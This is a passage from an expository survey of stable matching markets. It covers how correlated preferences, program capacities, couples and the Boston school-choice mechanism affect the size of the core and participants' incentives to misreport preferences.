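Short lists and unequal numbers both keep the core small by giving rejection chains more places to end. Roth and Peranson suggested shared tastes as another reason for the small core in the residency match. When one side agrees completely, there is only one stable matching. With partial agreement, separate proofs for the same model of shared tastes show that all stable matchings are nearly alike and that their number grows exponentially with the market. These results are consistent because the first concerns how much the matchings differ and the second concerns how many there are.

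### Three different measures

Gimbert and colleagues describe a market that shows how far the measures can diverge. All applicants start with the same ranking of the programs, w1, w2, w3 and so on. Each applicant then swaps w1 and w2 with probability 1/2, and likewise for w3 and w4 and each later pair. The programs rank the applicants in the same way. In every stable matching, the top two applicants get the top two programs, the next two get the next two, and so on. Each group of two applicants and two programs is one of the 16 two-by-two markets counted earlier, so it has two stable matchings with probability 1/8.

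| Market with 1,000 on each side | Stable matchings | Participants with several stable partners | Average gap in rank between best and worst stable partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform lists | 2,540 on average | 95% | about 130 places |
| Swaps within neighbouring pairs | typically about 2⁶², or 5 × 10¹⁸ | 12.5% | 1/8 of a place |
| Applicants uniform, programs in full agreement | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The market with neighbouring pairs has so many stable matchings because the numbers of choices in separate groups multiply. But when applicants propose, only one program in eight could gain by truncating its list, and each of those would move up by just one place. The number of stable matchings doesn't determine how many participants can gain or by how much. The share of participants with several stable partners shows how many can gain, and the difference in rank between those partners limits the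 size of the gain.

### Popularity lists: uniform tastes are nearly the worst case

In Immorlica and Mahdian's model, applicants draw short lists from a popularity distribution D. Gimbert and colleagues use the same kind of draw but allow lists of any length. They follow one applicant through the procedure of Knuth and colleagues, this time with programs proposing. The probability that the kth proposer is the applicant's favourite so far is no longer 1/k but that program's share of the combined popularity of all the programs that have proposed. These probabilities still add up to a logarithm. If an applicant finds d programs acceptable and has at least one stable partner, the expected number of stable partners is at most

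1 + ln d + the average of ln(D(best)/D(worst)),

where "best" and "worst" are the applicant's best and worst stable partners.

The last term can be large for one applicant. If program i has popularity proportional to 0.99^i and the other participants' lists are the worst possible, one applicant can have about 1 percent of all programs as stable partners.

However, the term cancels in the sum over all applicants when they all use the same D. With N participants on each side and complete lists, each program is the best stable partner of exactly one applicant and the worst of exactly one, so its popularity is added once and subtracted once. The expected number of pairs that occur in some stable matching is therefore at most N + N ln N. Gimbert and colleagues prove the same bound for incomplete lists and unequal numbers, with N as the size of the smaller side. The bound also holds when each applicant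 and program give each other the same popularity, for example because they share interests.

For N = 1,000, the upper bound on the average is 7.9 stable partners per participant, compared with about 6.9 in the uniform model, so a common popularity distribution can raise the average only slightly above the uniform level. But the bound does not prove that shared tastes make the core small, since with an average of 7.9 every participant could have several stable partners.

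### When the gap is small and when partners are unique

Another theorem by Gimbert and colleagues limits the gap in rank when each applicant independently draws a list that stays fairly close to a common ranking of the programs. The programs' lists can be arbitrary. The distribution of applicants' lists must be "regular", meaning that learning that an applicant ranks w above some other programs never makes it more likely that the applicant ranks a further program above w. Sorting programs by independent random scores always satisfies this condition.

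Let u_k be the highest odds, over all applicants and positions, that an applicant prefers a program to one that is k places above it in the common ranking. The expected gap between an applicant's best and worst stable partners is then at most

(1 + 2·exp(Σ k·u_k)) · Σ k²·u_k.

This limit does not depend on market size as long as the sums are finite. Suppose each program is half as popular as the one above it. Then u_k = 2^(−k), the two sums are 2 and 6, and the limit is 6(1 + 2e²), or about 95 places. In a uniform market with a million participants on each side, the average gap is about 70,000 places.

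The constant can be enormous when tastes vary more. In another of the paper's examples, each applicant gives program i a score of i plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and prefers programs with lower scores. The constant is about 780 places for σ = 1 and a billion for σ = 2. The theorem shows that the gap stops growing, but it gives a useful figure only when applicants agree closely.

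Even when the gap is small, many participants can have a second stable partner. To show that most have only one, Gimbert and colleagues add three conditions: u_k must shrink exponentially in k, all lists must be complete, and the programs' lists must be uniformly random. The expected share of participants with more than one stable partner then tends to zero.

Uniform lists for programs help keep the core small because two applicants can swap programs only if each program would take the other's applicant before anyone else it could attract. When a program ranks applicants at random, its next choice is usually someone at a much less popular program, who would gladly move. In the market with neighbouring pairs, each program's next choice is the other applicant in the same group, and the share stays at 1/8 however large the market is. Agreement on both sides can therefore produce a larger core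 than agreement on one side.

### Mallows lists

The neighbouring-pairs market allows only one kind of disagreement. The Mallows distribution, which C. L. Mallows introduced in 1957, allows every ordering but makes those further from a common ranking less likely. The probability of a list is proportional to φ raised to the number of inversions, which are pairs of programs that the list puts in the opposite order to the common ranking. The parameter φ is between 0 and 1. If φ = 0, all applicants submit the common ranking, and if φ = 1, their lists are uniformly random.

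With three programs and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are as follows.

| List | Inversions | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3 | 0 | 1 | 8/21 (38%) |
| w1, w3, w2 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 (19%) |
| w2, w1, w3 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 (19%) |
| w2, w3, w1 | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 (9.5%) |
| w3, w1, w2 | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 (9.5%) |
| w3, w2, w1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/21 (4.8%) |

The weights add up to 21/8, and dividing each weight by this total gives a probability. To find the total for a list of any length, suppose an applicant fills in the list from the top. Choosing the ith-best remaining program creates i − 1 inversions, so this choice has weight φ^(i−1). With j programs left, the weights of the possible choices add up to 1 + φ + ... + φ^(j−1), or (1 − φ^j)/(1 − φ). The total is the product of these sums for j = 1 to n, which for three programs is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 21/8. The formula printed in *Random Matching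 Markets with Correlated Preferences* mistakenly has 1 − φ^n in the denominator instead of 1 − φ, which would give 24/49, but the paper's worked example uses the correct 21/8.

### Partners of similar standing

In that paper, Bill Wang studies markets in which both sides have Mallows lists. He proves that for any fixed φ below 1, every stable matching pairs participants with similar positions in the two common rankings.

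The proof first shows that all participants are very likely to be near their common positions on every list. The probability that a given list places a given participant d or more places from their common position is at most 2φ^d. This bound falls so quickly that, with high probability, a distance of order log n is enough for every entry on every list. For φ = 0.5 and 1,000 participants on each side, there is at least a 98.5 percent chance that every entry is less than 28 places from its common position. For a million on each side, the corresponding distance is 48 places, with about the same probability.

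Wang then uses a lemma that Holzman and Samet published in 2014. Δ is the largest difference between the highest and lowest ranks that any one participant receives. In any stable matching, the rank an applicant gives their program and the rank the program gives the applicant differ by at most 2Δ.

With equal numbers and complete lists, a bound of this kind follows from a counting argument. Suppose everyone appears on every list fewer than d places from their common position, and applicant m is matched to a program w whose position is at least 4d places lower than m's own. A line halfway between the two positions has m above it and w below it, so some program w′ above the line must be matched to an applicant m′ below it. Program w′ is at least 2d places above w, so m prefers w′ to w. Applicant m is at least 2d places above m′, so w′ prefers m to m′. Therefore m and w′ block the matching, so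 the matching is not stable. The same argument with the sides reversed rules out a program matched to a much lower applicant.

For φ = 0.5, the positions of stable partners therefore very likely differ by fewer than 112 places in a market of 1,000 (11 percent of the market) and fewer than 192 in a market of a million (0.02 percent). Since each applicant gets a program at about the same position as their own, the average rank is close to n/2 on both sides in every stable matching. Wang finds that this remains true for matched participants when one side outnumbers the other, so the short-side advantage disappears.

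The theorem holds φ fixed as the market grows, so the correlation it assumes is strong in a large market, although Wang describes the result as the effect of even a weak correlation. With φ = 0.99, a program can easily be 100 places higher or lower on an individual list than in the common ranking. In a market of 1,000, that is considerable disagreement, and the argument gives no useful bound. In a market of a million, the same φ means that everyone agrees almost exactly on which tenth of the market a program belongs to, and the argument shows that stable partners are within about 13,000 places of each other, or 1.3 percent of the market.

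Wang's theorem also bounds ranks but not the number of participants who can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the average rank is 500 and every program could get a match ten places higher on its list by truncating it, the average would change by only 2 percent.

### Exponentially many stable matchings

Hoffman, Levy and Mossel (2023), in *Stable Matchings with Correlated Preferences*, prove that with the same lists and the same φ on both sides, the number of stable matchings grows like e^(gn) for every φ strictly between 0 and 1, where g is a positive constant that depends on φ. This is about as fast as possible, since there is a constant C such that no market has more than C^n stable matchings.

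The proof works by finding cutpoints, which are places in the common rankings where the market splits in two. Every stable matching consists of a stable matching of the participants above the cutpoint and a stable matching of those below it, and every such pair forms a stable matching of the whole market. The total number of stable matchings is therefore the product of the numbers for the two parts.

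Hoffman and colleagues find cutpoints by looking for places around which all the lists follow the common ranking closely. Lists may deviate more for participants further away, up to one-twentieth of a combined distance from the cutpoint. If a stable matching then paired a participant far above the cutpoint with one below it, stability would require another such match in the opposite direction, involving someone even higher up. That match would require another, and so on, which is impossible in a finite market.

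A fixed share of positions are cutpoints, so the market breaks into blocks whose average size does not grow with n. A fixed share of these blocks have at least two stable matchings. This is consistent with Wang's result, because moving from one stable matching to another only rearranges partners within blocks, and nobody moves far.

The proof also implies that when both sides have Mallows lists with a fixed φ, the share of participants who have several stable partners does not tend to zero. Every block with two stable matchings contains at least two applicants and two programs with several stable partners, and the number of such blocks grows in proportion to n. Some programs can therefore always get an applicant they prefer by truncating their lists when applicants propose, but that applicant is only a few places higher on their list.

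The proof gives no realistic estimate of the share of positions that are cutpoints. For φ = 0.5, its lower bound is less than 2^(−600,000). In simulations reported in *Fair Stable Matching Meets Correlated Preferences* (2022), Mallows markets with φ = 0.5 had a median of 16 stable matchings with 150 participants on each side and 144 with 300. With uniform lists, the medians were 82 and 209. The typical Mallows market therefore had fewer stable matchings at both sizes, but its number grew faster. The largest number found with 300 participants on each side was 147,456 for Mallows lists and 1,262 for uniform lists.

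These medians allow a rough estimate of how many people could gain. If the 144 stable matchings came from independent choices between two options, there would be about seven choices. If each choice swapped the programs of two applicants, about 14 of the 300 applicants, or 5 percent, would have a second stable partner. The same calculation for 150 participants gives eight applicants, also 5 percent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some choices involve more than two applicants. By contrast, in the uniform model the large majority of participants have several stable partners at these sizes.

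### Tastes based on closeness

Participants can also have similar interests without agreeing about who is best. In the model of Karkeh Abadi and Prabhakar, n participants on each side answer k yes-or-no questions at random. Each participant ranks the other side by the number of answers they share, breaking ties at random. Karkeh Abadi and Prabhakar prove that a participant has the same number of answers in common with their partner in every stable matching, so a participant could gain only a partner who ranks higher in the tie-break.

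There can still be exponentially many stable matchings, for instance when the number of possible sets of answers, 2^k, is about n. The probability that exactly two applicants and two programs share a given set of answers is then about 3.4 percent. These four prefer each other to everyone else, so they form a separate two-by-two market, which has two stable matchings with probability 1/8. With a million participants on each side, about 4,200 such groups have two stable matchings. These groups contain less than 1 percent of participants, but they are enough to give the whole market at least about 2^4,200 stable matchings.

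With far fewer questions, the share of participants with several stable partners tends to zero. Many people then give identical answers and form a large group with the same tastes, but such a group almost never has exactly as many applicants as programs.

Other kinds of local taste leave more opportunity for manipulation. Rheingans-Yoo (2024), in *Large random matching markets with localized preference structures can exhibit large cores*, adapts the "small-world" network of Watts and Strogatz, in which most links join neighbours and a few reach across the network. In the resulting model, incentives to manipulate remain substantial even when the market is large and one side outnumbers the other.

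Local tastes can have this effect because a vacancy ends only the rejection chains that reach it. If applicants accept only the two programs in their own group, as in the split market described earlier, adding 100 programs outside the groups makes the numbers unequal but leaves the matching in every group unchanged. Rheingans-Yoo concludes that market size and unequal numbers may not be enough to explain why real markets have small cores.

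### Funded and unfunded places in Hungary

In the markets discussed so far, participants care only about whom they match with. In Hungary, applicants to higher education also care whether the state pays for their place or they pay tuition, and they rank the two versions of a program separately. Biró, Hassidim and colleagues (2020) show in *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* that such preferences can make the core large.

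Suppose a program has one funded and one unfunded place and ranks a rich applicant above a poor one. The rich applicant prefers funding but is willing to pay, while the poor applicant can attend only with funding. Two outcomes are stable. In one, the rich applicant gets the funded place, the poor applicant gets nothing and the unfunded place stays empty. In the other, the rich applicant pays and the poor applicant gets the funded place. The rich applicant would still prefer the funded place, but the program refuses because it would lose the poor applicant. Without financial terms, every stable matching fills the same places, but here one stable outcome fills one place and the other fills two.

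Biró and colleagues looked for such alternatives with a "preference flip" algorithm:

1. Find the applicants who rank the funded and unfunded versions of a program next to each other. They want to attend that program whether or not they get funding.
2. Swap the two versions on their lists, so that the unfunded version comes first.
3. Run deferred acceptance with applicants proposing.
4. Check whether the result is stable for the original lists. If not, undo some of the swaps and repeat.

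They applied the algorithm to the 2007 lists of 108,854 applicants. About half had listed only funded places, while 15.5 percent had listed both versions of some program consecutively. The algorithm assigned 85,688 applicants, 1.9 percent more than the 84,130 assigned under deferred acceptance. Under the algorithm, 4,798 applicants did better and 4,260 did worse, together 8.3 percent of all applicants. Most of those who did worse kept their program but lost their funding. The journal version, *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* (2025), reports the same 1.9 percent increase.

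Running deferred acceptance once from each side shows almost none of this. Only eight applicants got a different result when the proposing side changed, because both versions give funding to the highest-ranked applicants in each program. Those eight are also the only applicants who could have gained by misreporting under the 2007 mechanism, in which programs proposed. Few applicants in this market could therefore manipulate deferred acceptance, even though the core is large.

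Programs gain power when they know which applicants are willing to pay, because they can refuse those applicants funding and use it to attract others. Biró and colleagues estimate that a program with empty unfunded places could enrol 3.6 more applicants on average by doing this alone. If the clearinghouse adopted the preference flip algorithm, applicants who are willing to pay would have a reason to hide that by listing only the funded version of a program.

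Biró and colleagues also show that the result depends on how applicants form their lists. If each applicant picks k programs at random and ranks their 2k funded and unfunded versions in random order, some applicants rank both versions of a program consecutively and others do not. The preference flip algorithm then assigns more applicants than deferred acceptance, by a percentage that does not vanish as the market grows. If each applicant instead draws 2k versions at random from the whole market, hardly anyone lists both versions of the same program, and the share of applicants whose assignment differs between stable outcomes tends to zero, as in Immorlica and Mahdian's theorem. In the Israeli match for master's programs in psychology, where the overwhelming majority of applicants rank programs without regard to funding, the preference flip algorithm did not increase the number of applicants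 assigned.

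## From counting manipulators to predicting behaviour

The counts so far show how many participants could gain by lying if everyone else told the truth. To predict behaviour, we have to let everyone choose at once. In the two-by-two market used to prove Roth's theorem, each program can gain by truncating its list when applicants propose. But if one does, both programs get their first choice, and the other no longer has a reason to lie. In other markets, one participant's lie can give others a reason to lie.

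Economists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Everyone being honest is an equilibrium only if nobody can gain by lying, so it fails if even one participant among thousands can. One response is to assume that those who can gain will lie, and check that everyone else still wants to be honest. Another is to settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount.

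### Three corollaries

Immorlica and Mahdian drew three conclusions about behaviour from their counting theorem, which assumes that applicants draw lists of k programs from a popularity distribution D.

The first is that, under any stable mechanism, the probability that a given participant could do better by lying when everyone else is honest tends to zero as the market grows. The proof uses the counting theorem to show that the participant almost certainly has at most one stable partner. No lie can get anyone a better partner than their best stable partner, so honesty is a best reply for a participant who has at most one.

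The second corollary assumes that everyone knows all the lists. When applicants propose, there is an equilibrium in which the expected share of honest participants tends to 1. All the applicants are honest, and so are the programs with at most one stable partner. Each remaining program cuts its list just below its best stable partner. The programs' best matching is then the only stable matching for the submitted lists, so each program gets its best stable partner under those lists and cannot get anyone it ranks higher. Everyone it cut is worse. The applicants cannot gain either, because truth-telling is a dominant strategy for proposers.

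In the third corollary, participants know only how the others' lists are distributed, and the programs propose. It is then an approximate equilibrium for everyone to be honest, meaning that in a large enough market, no applicant can improve the expected rank of their match by more than a factor of 1 + ε by lying. The proof again considers one applicant, who almost certainly has only one stable partner. In the rare remaining cases, a lie might move the applicant from their kth choice to their first. Since k is fixed, these cases add at most k² times a vanishing probability to the factor.

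The counting theorem bounds the average share of programs with several stable partners. That is enough for the second proof, but not for the first and third, which require a bound for a particular participant.

### How a popular program keeps its incentive

Kojima and Pathak (2009) showed in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* that this gap matters. Their example resembles the earlier one in which two programs have 90 percent of the popularity, but here w1 and w2 have a third each and the others share the remaining third equally. Program w1 ranks m2 first and m1 second, and w2 ranks them in the opposite order.

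With probability 1/36, regardless of market size, m1 ranks w1 first and w2 second, while m2 ranks w2 first and w1 second. In that case, when applicants propose, w1 gets m1 by reporting honestly but can get m2 by listing only m2, so the first corollary is false for w1.

A program that does not know the applicants' lists takes a risk if it truncates its own. Suppose m2 is worth 1 to w1 and everyone else is worth at most 0.02. If w1 lists only m2, it gains at least 0.98 with probability at least 1/36 and otherwise loses at most 0.02, so it benefits on average. If w1 valued its second and third choices almost as highly as its first, honesty could give it a higher expected value. The example rules out honesty as an approximate equilibrium for some valuations but not for all.

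Kojima and Pathak write that the example also refutes the third corollary, which is about applicants who care about expected rank, but we need to change the numbers to see it fail. Suppose w2 has 60 percent of the popularity and w1 has 30 percent, applicants list two programs, and being unmatched counts as a third choice. The programs propose, and m1's true list is w1, w2. If m1 drops w2, he moves up from second choice to first whenever m2's list is w2, w1, which has probability 45 percent. He falls from second choice to unmatched only if m2 lists w1 first, or lists it second after one of the minor programs, which together have probability at most 33 percent. On average he gains at least 0.12 places, however large the market is.

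### Sufficient thickness

The two programs keep their incentive because no vacant program is nearly as popular as they are. A rejected applicant is therefore much more likely to try one of these two next than any particular vacant program. Kojima and Pathak rule this out with a condition they call sufficient thickness. For some fixed number t, they count the programs that are at least 1/t times as popular as the most popular program and have more places than applicants who list them. A market is sufficiently thick if the expected number of such programs grows without limit as the market grows.

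Suppose there are V such programs and a program w with one place rejects its partner. Each draw is at least 1/t times as likely to pick any given one of the V programs as to pick w. The probability that the chain reaches w before any of them is therefore at most t/(t + V). If t = 10 and V = 1,000, this bound is about 1 percent, even for the most popular program. Under the counting theorem's weaker assumptions, such a bound holds only for the less popular programs.

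When applicants propose in a sufficiently thick market, it is an approximate equilibrium for all programs to be honest. The theorem assumes that programs know the distribution of applicants' lists but not the lists themselves, and that there is an upper limit on how much any applicant can be worth. The market is thick enough if all programs are equally popular, or if the top program is never more than t times as popular as, say, the median program. In the example above, w1 is n − 2 times as popular as the median program.

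Thickness describes how a market changes as it grows, so data from one market of fixed size cannot confirm it. But the same method can bound the possible gain in a particular market if there is enough data on both sides' preferences. Kojima and Pathak also extend the equilibrium result to applicants who belong to different groups, each with its own popularity distribution. They had New York City in mind, where more than 80 percent of high school applicants rank a program in their own borough first.

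### Programs with several places

Most real programs and schools have more than one place, which gives them more ways to manipulate. Kojima and Pathak illustrate this with two programs and five applicants:

| Participant | Places | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | 3 | m1, m2, m3, m4, m5 |
| w2 | 1 | m3, m2, m1, m4, m5 |
| m1 | – | w2, w1 |
| m2, m3, m4 and m5 | – | w1, w2 |

When applicants propose and everyone is honest, w1 gets m2, m3 and m4, while w2 gets m1. Applicant m5 is unmatched.

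Suppose w1 leaves m3 off its list. Applicant m3 then proposes to w2, which rejects m1, and m1 proposes to w1. Program w1 ends up with m1, m2 and m4, so it has exchanged its third choice for its first. Truncation cannot achieve this, because w1 would have to cut m4 and m5 along with m3, and it would end up with only m1 and m2 and an empty place.

Program w1 can also report fewer places than it has. If it reports only one, it keeps m2 at first and rejects the others. Applicant m3 again displaces m1 from w2, and w1 replaces m2 with m1. Program w1 gains if it values m1 alone more than m2, m3 and m4 together. Underreporting places was a practical concern in New York City, where a deputy chancellor said that under the old, unstable mechanism a school with room for 100 ninth-graders might declare 40 places and fill the other 60 privately.

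The honest outcome in this example is the same if the programs propose, so there is only one stable matching. Yet w1 can gain by dropping m3, whichever side proposes. The test based on stable partners therefore fails for programs with several places. Having the same applicants in every stable matching is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be unable to gain.

Without that test, one would have to check every report w1 could make. With five applicants and three places, w1 can submit 325 different lists and report one, two or three places, for a total of 975 reports. Kojima and Pathak proved that it is enough to consider dropping strategies, which leave some applicants off the true list and change nothing else. With five applicants, there are only 2⁵ = 32 of these.

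If all applicants are acceptable, the proof is short. Suppose w can get a set T of applicants by lying. Then w can also get T by reporting all its places and submitting its true list with everyone outside T removed. The matching that the lie produced is stable for this report too, since w already has everyone it lists. Every program fills the same number of places in all stable matchings, so any stable mechanism must give w all of T.

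A large market still has far too many dropping strategies to check, but a second lemma reduces the task to a few rejection chains. Each chain starts from the stable matching that is best for applicants, when a program w rejects some of the applicants it holds. They then propose to programs further down their lists, which may displace other applicants. If no choice of rejected applicants leads to a new proposal to w, no dropping strategy can help w. In the example, w1 receives a new proposal from m1 if it rejects m3, but none if it rejects m4, because w2 prefers m1 to m4. A program with three places has only eight sets of applicants to consider rejecting, however many applicants there are. A new proposal does not guarantee a gain, so this method may overcount the programs that can manipulate but never undercounts them.

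The rest of the proof follows Immorlica and Mahdian's argument that a chain usually reaches a vacancy before it returns to w. The theorem keeps their assumptions about both sides' preference lists. It also assumes that no program has more than a fixed number of places and that the number of applicants is at most a fixed multiple of the number of programs.

Under these assumptions, if applicants propose and everyone else is honest, the expected share of programs that could gain by misreporting their list, their number of places or both tends to zero as the market grows. This holds even if the list length grows with the market, as long as it grows more slowly than ln n. The theorem therefore covers programs that hide places, which Roth and Peranson could study only by experiment. Kojima and Pathak attribute the result to "vanishing market power" rather than to a small core, because in a large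 market other programs absorb the effects of a rejection.

They also cite evidence from Boston's public schools. In the first two years of deferred acceptance there, the students' best and the schools' best stable matchings were identical for elementary schools and differed for at most three students in middle schools. More than 90 percent of elementary applicants ranked five schools or fewer. These figures show that the core was very small, but a school might still have been able to gain by dropping students or hiding places, because schools have many places and the stable-partner test does not apply to them.

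### Couples

Couples who look for jobs together create a further difficulty because a stable matching may not exist. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2010) gives an example with one couple, one single applicant m and two programs with one place each. The couple will accept jobs only if the first partner works at w1 and the second at w2. Applicant m prefers w1 to w2. Program w1 prefers the first partner to m, but w2 prefers m to the second partner.

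If the couple gets both places, m is unmatched and blocks with w2. If m is at w1, w2 is empty, and the couple and both programs would prefer that the couple take both places. If m is at w2 or unmatched, w1 is empty and blocks with m. Every matching is therefore unstable.

Kojima and colleagues use random preferences to show that this is unlikely in a large market. Their procedure runs deferred acceptance for the single applicants, then lets the couples apply one at a time to pairs of programs, and finally places the single applicants whom the couples displaced. The procedure fails if anyone applies to a program where a member of another couple has already applied. Otherwise, the result is stable. If there are relatively few couples and lists are not too long, the probability of success tends to 1 as the market grows, and honesty by everyone becomes an approximate equilibrium under a mechanism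 built on this procedure.

They tested the existence result on nine years of data from the American market for psychology internships, which had on average about 3,010 single applicants, 19 couples and 1,094 programs a year. A stable matching existed every year. The best-known condition that guarantees a stable matching is that a couple is better off whenever one partner gets a better job and both partners' jobs are acceptable. Of 167 couples, 166 submitted lists that violated this condition. Many couples want to live in the same area, so a better job in another city can make them worse off. On average, 63 single applicants a year got a worse placement because couples were in the market, or about three per couple.

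Only 0.8 percent of applicants ranked the most popular program first, far below the one-third in Kojima and Pathak's example. But this figure comes from the lists applicants submitted, which may differ from their true preferences. Kojima and colleagues defend treating the lists as true partly by citing their own theorem that honesty is an approximate equilibrium, so the data cannot be independent evidence that participants are honest.

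### How much is there to gain?

All these results rely on short lists. Lee (2016), in *Incentive Compatibility of Large Centralized Matching Markets*, objects that short lists may be a consequence of weak incentives to manipulate rather than their cause. Interviews are expensive, so programs interview candidates they think they can get, already taking into account what they could achieve by manipulating. He adds that if lists are both short and similar, many participants must stay unmatched, but only 4.3 percent of positions in the 2015 residency match were vacant.

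Lee's own model therefore has complete lists and n participants on each side. Many participants may then have several stable partners, and he asks how much better the best of these is than the worst. Each potential partner has a common value, which is the same for everyone, and a private value, which is specific to the pair. In the linear version, the utility of a match is λ times the partner's common value plus 1 − λ times the private value. The values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The theorem allows any continuous utility function that increases in both values, provided the values have upper limits.

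Lee proved that in a large market nearly everyone gets almost the same utility from all their stable partners. They match with someone whose standing is similar to their own and whose private value to them is close to the maximum. For example, if λ = 1/2, a program with a common value of 0.8 gets a utility of about 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 in every stable matching. In a one-to-one market, nobody can gain more from lying than the difference in utility between their best and worst stable partners, so most participants have little to gain.

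The proof is easiest to follow if each side has three tiers of equal size, everyone in a tier has the same common value, and utility is the sum of the common and private values. In the stable matching that is worst for programs, call a top-tier program disappointed if its utility is more than ε below the most it could get from a middle-tier applicant.

1. There are 2n/3 applicants in the top two tiers, but top-tier programs can take only n/3 of them. At least n/3 are therefore matched with lower programs or unmatched.
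2. A disappointed program would prefer any of these applicants whose private value to it exceeds 1 − ε.
3. Let d be the difference in common value between top-tier and middle-tier programs. Each of these applicants would prefer the disappointed program if its private value to them exceeds 1 − d.
4. If both conditions hold, the pair blocks the matching. Each pair meets both with probability εd, so in a stable matching every one of these pairs must fail to do so.

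With 27,000 participants on each side, ε = 0.1 and d = 0.5, a pair meets both conditions with probability 5 percent. If 28 of the 9,000 top-tier programs were disappointed, they would form 252,000 pairs with 9,000 of these applicants, none of which could meet both conditions. The probability of this is negligible even after we multiply it by the number of ways to choose the programs and the applicants. Lee uses a general theorem about random graphs to bound the number of disappointed programs at the order of ln n.

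For the full model, Lee divides the common values into narrow bands and applies the same argument to each. The proved rate of convergence is slow. For λ = 1/2 and n = 26,000, the theorem allows utilities to differ from their predicted level by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations of that size, the average difference between a program's best and worst stable partners was only 0.0034 for λ = 1/4, 0.0013 for λ = 1/2 and 0.0004 for λ = 3/4.

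At realistic sizes, the gains are small largely because of common values. Without common values, λ is 0 and the preference lists are uniformly random. The average ranks in the uniform model give a difference of about 0.1 for n = 26,000, roughly 30 times as large as for λ = 1/4. The difference still tends to zero as n grows, but only like 1/ln n.

### From small gains to equilibrium

Even when the average gain from manipulation is small, a few participants may have a lot to gain, so honesty need not be an equilibrium. Lee deals with these participants much as Immorlica and Mahdian did in their second corollary. Those who could gain more than ε truncate their lists, and everyone else is honest. In a one-to-one market, these truncations can only narrow the range of stable matchings, so the honest participants have even less to gain. With high probability, a large market therefore has an approximate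 equilibrium in which nearly everyone is honest.

With several places per program, a dropping strategy can increase other programs' incentives to lie. Lee therefore proves the equilibrium result only for markets where applicants propose and programs manipulate only by truncating their lists and hiding places. In simulations with up to eight places per program and 26,000 applicants, the average possible gain per place was below 0.014.

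If participants know the common values but not other people's private values, most still have little to gain from lying when everyone else is honest. But Lee's proof that honesty is an approximate equilibrium covers only the case with no common values, because it is hard to trace how one participant's lie changes the incentives of others who do not know the lists.

A result in Agarwal's thesis supports the idea that lists can be short for harmless reasons. In several random models, almost all participants lose little by proposing only to a set of about ln n suitable partners, and doing so is again an approximate equilibrium.

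### What the measure of gain assumes

Lee's theorem needs enough randomness in preferences. Suppose a large market consists of many copies of a small market with two stable matchings, and copies of the same participant have the same utilities. The difference between the two matchings then stays the same however many copies there are.

It also needs an upper limit on private values. With a limit, a participant in a large market has many potential partners close to the best possible, so it matters little which of them they get. Suppose instead there are no common values and private values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no upper limit. A partner ranked r out of n is then worth about ln(n/r). In a market of 1,000, a program that moves from its 145th choice to between its seventh and eighth gains about 3, or three times the value of an average partner. In a market of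 a million, the corresponding gain is about 8.5. Kojima and Pathak's equilibrium theorem also assumes that utilities have an upper limit, but in their model the probability of a successful lie tends to zero as well.

How small the gains are also depends on whether participants care about utility or rank. In the uniform model, the average gap between a participant's best and worst stable partners is about 130 places in a market of 1,000 and about 70,000 in a market of a million. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the corresponding utility gaps are about 0.13 and 0.07. From the smaller market to the larger one, the gain in utility falls by almost half, while the gain in rank grows more than 500-fold.

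## The Boston school choice mechanism under random preferences

Students cannot gain by lying about their preferences under student-proposing deferred acceptance, but they can under immediate acceptance, which many school districts have used. Immediate acceptance is also called the Boston mechanism, after the city that used it before switching to deferred acceptance.

1. Each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school accepts applicants in order of priority until it is full, and rejects the rest. Acceptances are final.
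2. In round k, each student without a place applies to the kth school on their list. Schools with places left accept applicants in order of priority, and full schools reject everyone.
3. The procedure ends when every student has a place or has reached the end of their list.

A student who fails to get a popular first choice can therefore lose a place at their second choice to someone with lower priority who listed that school first. This happens in the earlier five-round example if the m's are students and the w's are schools. Student m3 has the highest priority at w2 but prefers w1.

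| Mechanism and lists | m1 gets | m2 gets | m3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, all honest | w1 (2nd choice) | w3 (3rd) | w2 (2nd) |
| Boston, all honest | w2 (1st) | w1 (1st) | w3 (3rd) |
| Boston, m3 lists w2 first | w3 (3rd) | w1 (1st) | w2 (2nd) |
| Boston, m3 lists w2 first and m1 lists w1 first | w1 (2nd) | w3 (3rd) | w2 (2nd) |

Once m3 lies, m1 has a reason to lie too. In the last row nobody can gain by changing their list, and the result is the same as under deferred acceptance.

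Districts knew about this problem. *Games of School Choice among Boston Students* (Ergin and Sönmez, 2003) quotes a 1994 report on Minneapolis, where the placement centre advised parents to list their true favourite first and then two "realistic" schools.

### What honest students get

Suppose n students rank n schools with one place each, and all lists are uniformly random. Under the Boston mechanism, students can get their first choice only in the first round, when every school that receives an application accepts exactly one student. A school receives no first-round applications with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, so the expected share of students who get their first choice is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. This share is 75 percent for n = 2 and 70 percent for n = 3, and it tends to 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, as n grows. Deferred acceptance gives only about 13 percent of students their first choice when n =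 1,000.

Pritchard and Wilson (2023), in *Asymptotic Welfare Performance of Boston Assignment Algorithms*, extended this calculation to later rounds. Let ω_k be the share of students without a place at the start of round k, which is also the share of schools that are vacant. Each of these students applies to a random school they have not yet tried. In a large market, a vacant school receives no application with probability e^(−ω_k), so

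ω_1 = 1 and ω_(k+1) = ω_k · e^(−ω_k).

| Round k | Without a place at the start | Placed in this round | One of top k choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 36.8% | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 5.7% | 80.3% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 3.5% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 2.4% | 86.2% |

Pritchard and Wilson assume that all schools use the same priority order, but these shares would be the same for any priorities, because priorities only decide which students get the places. With a common order, even the lowest-priority student gets their first choice with probability 37 percent, the chance that nobody else lists that school first.

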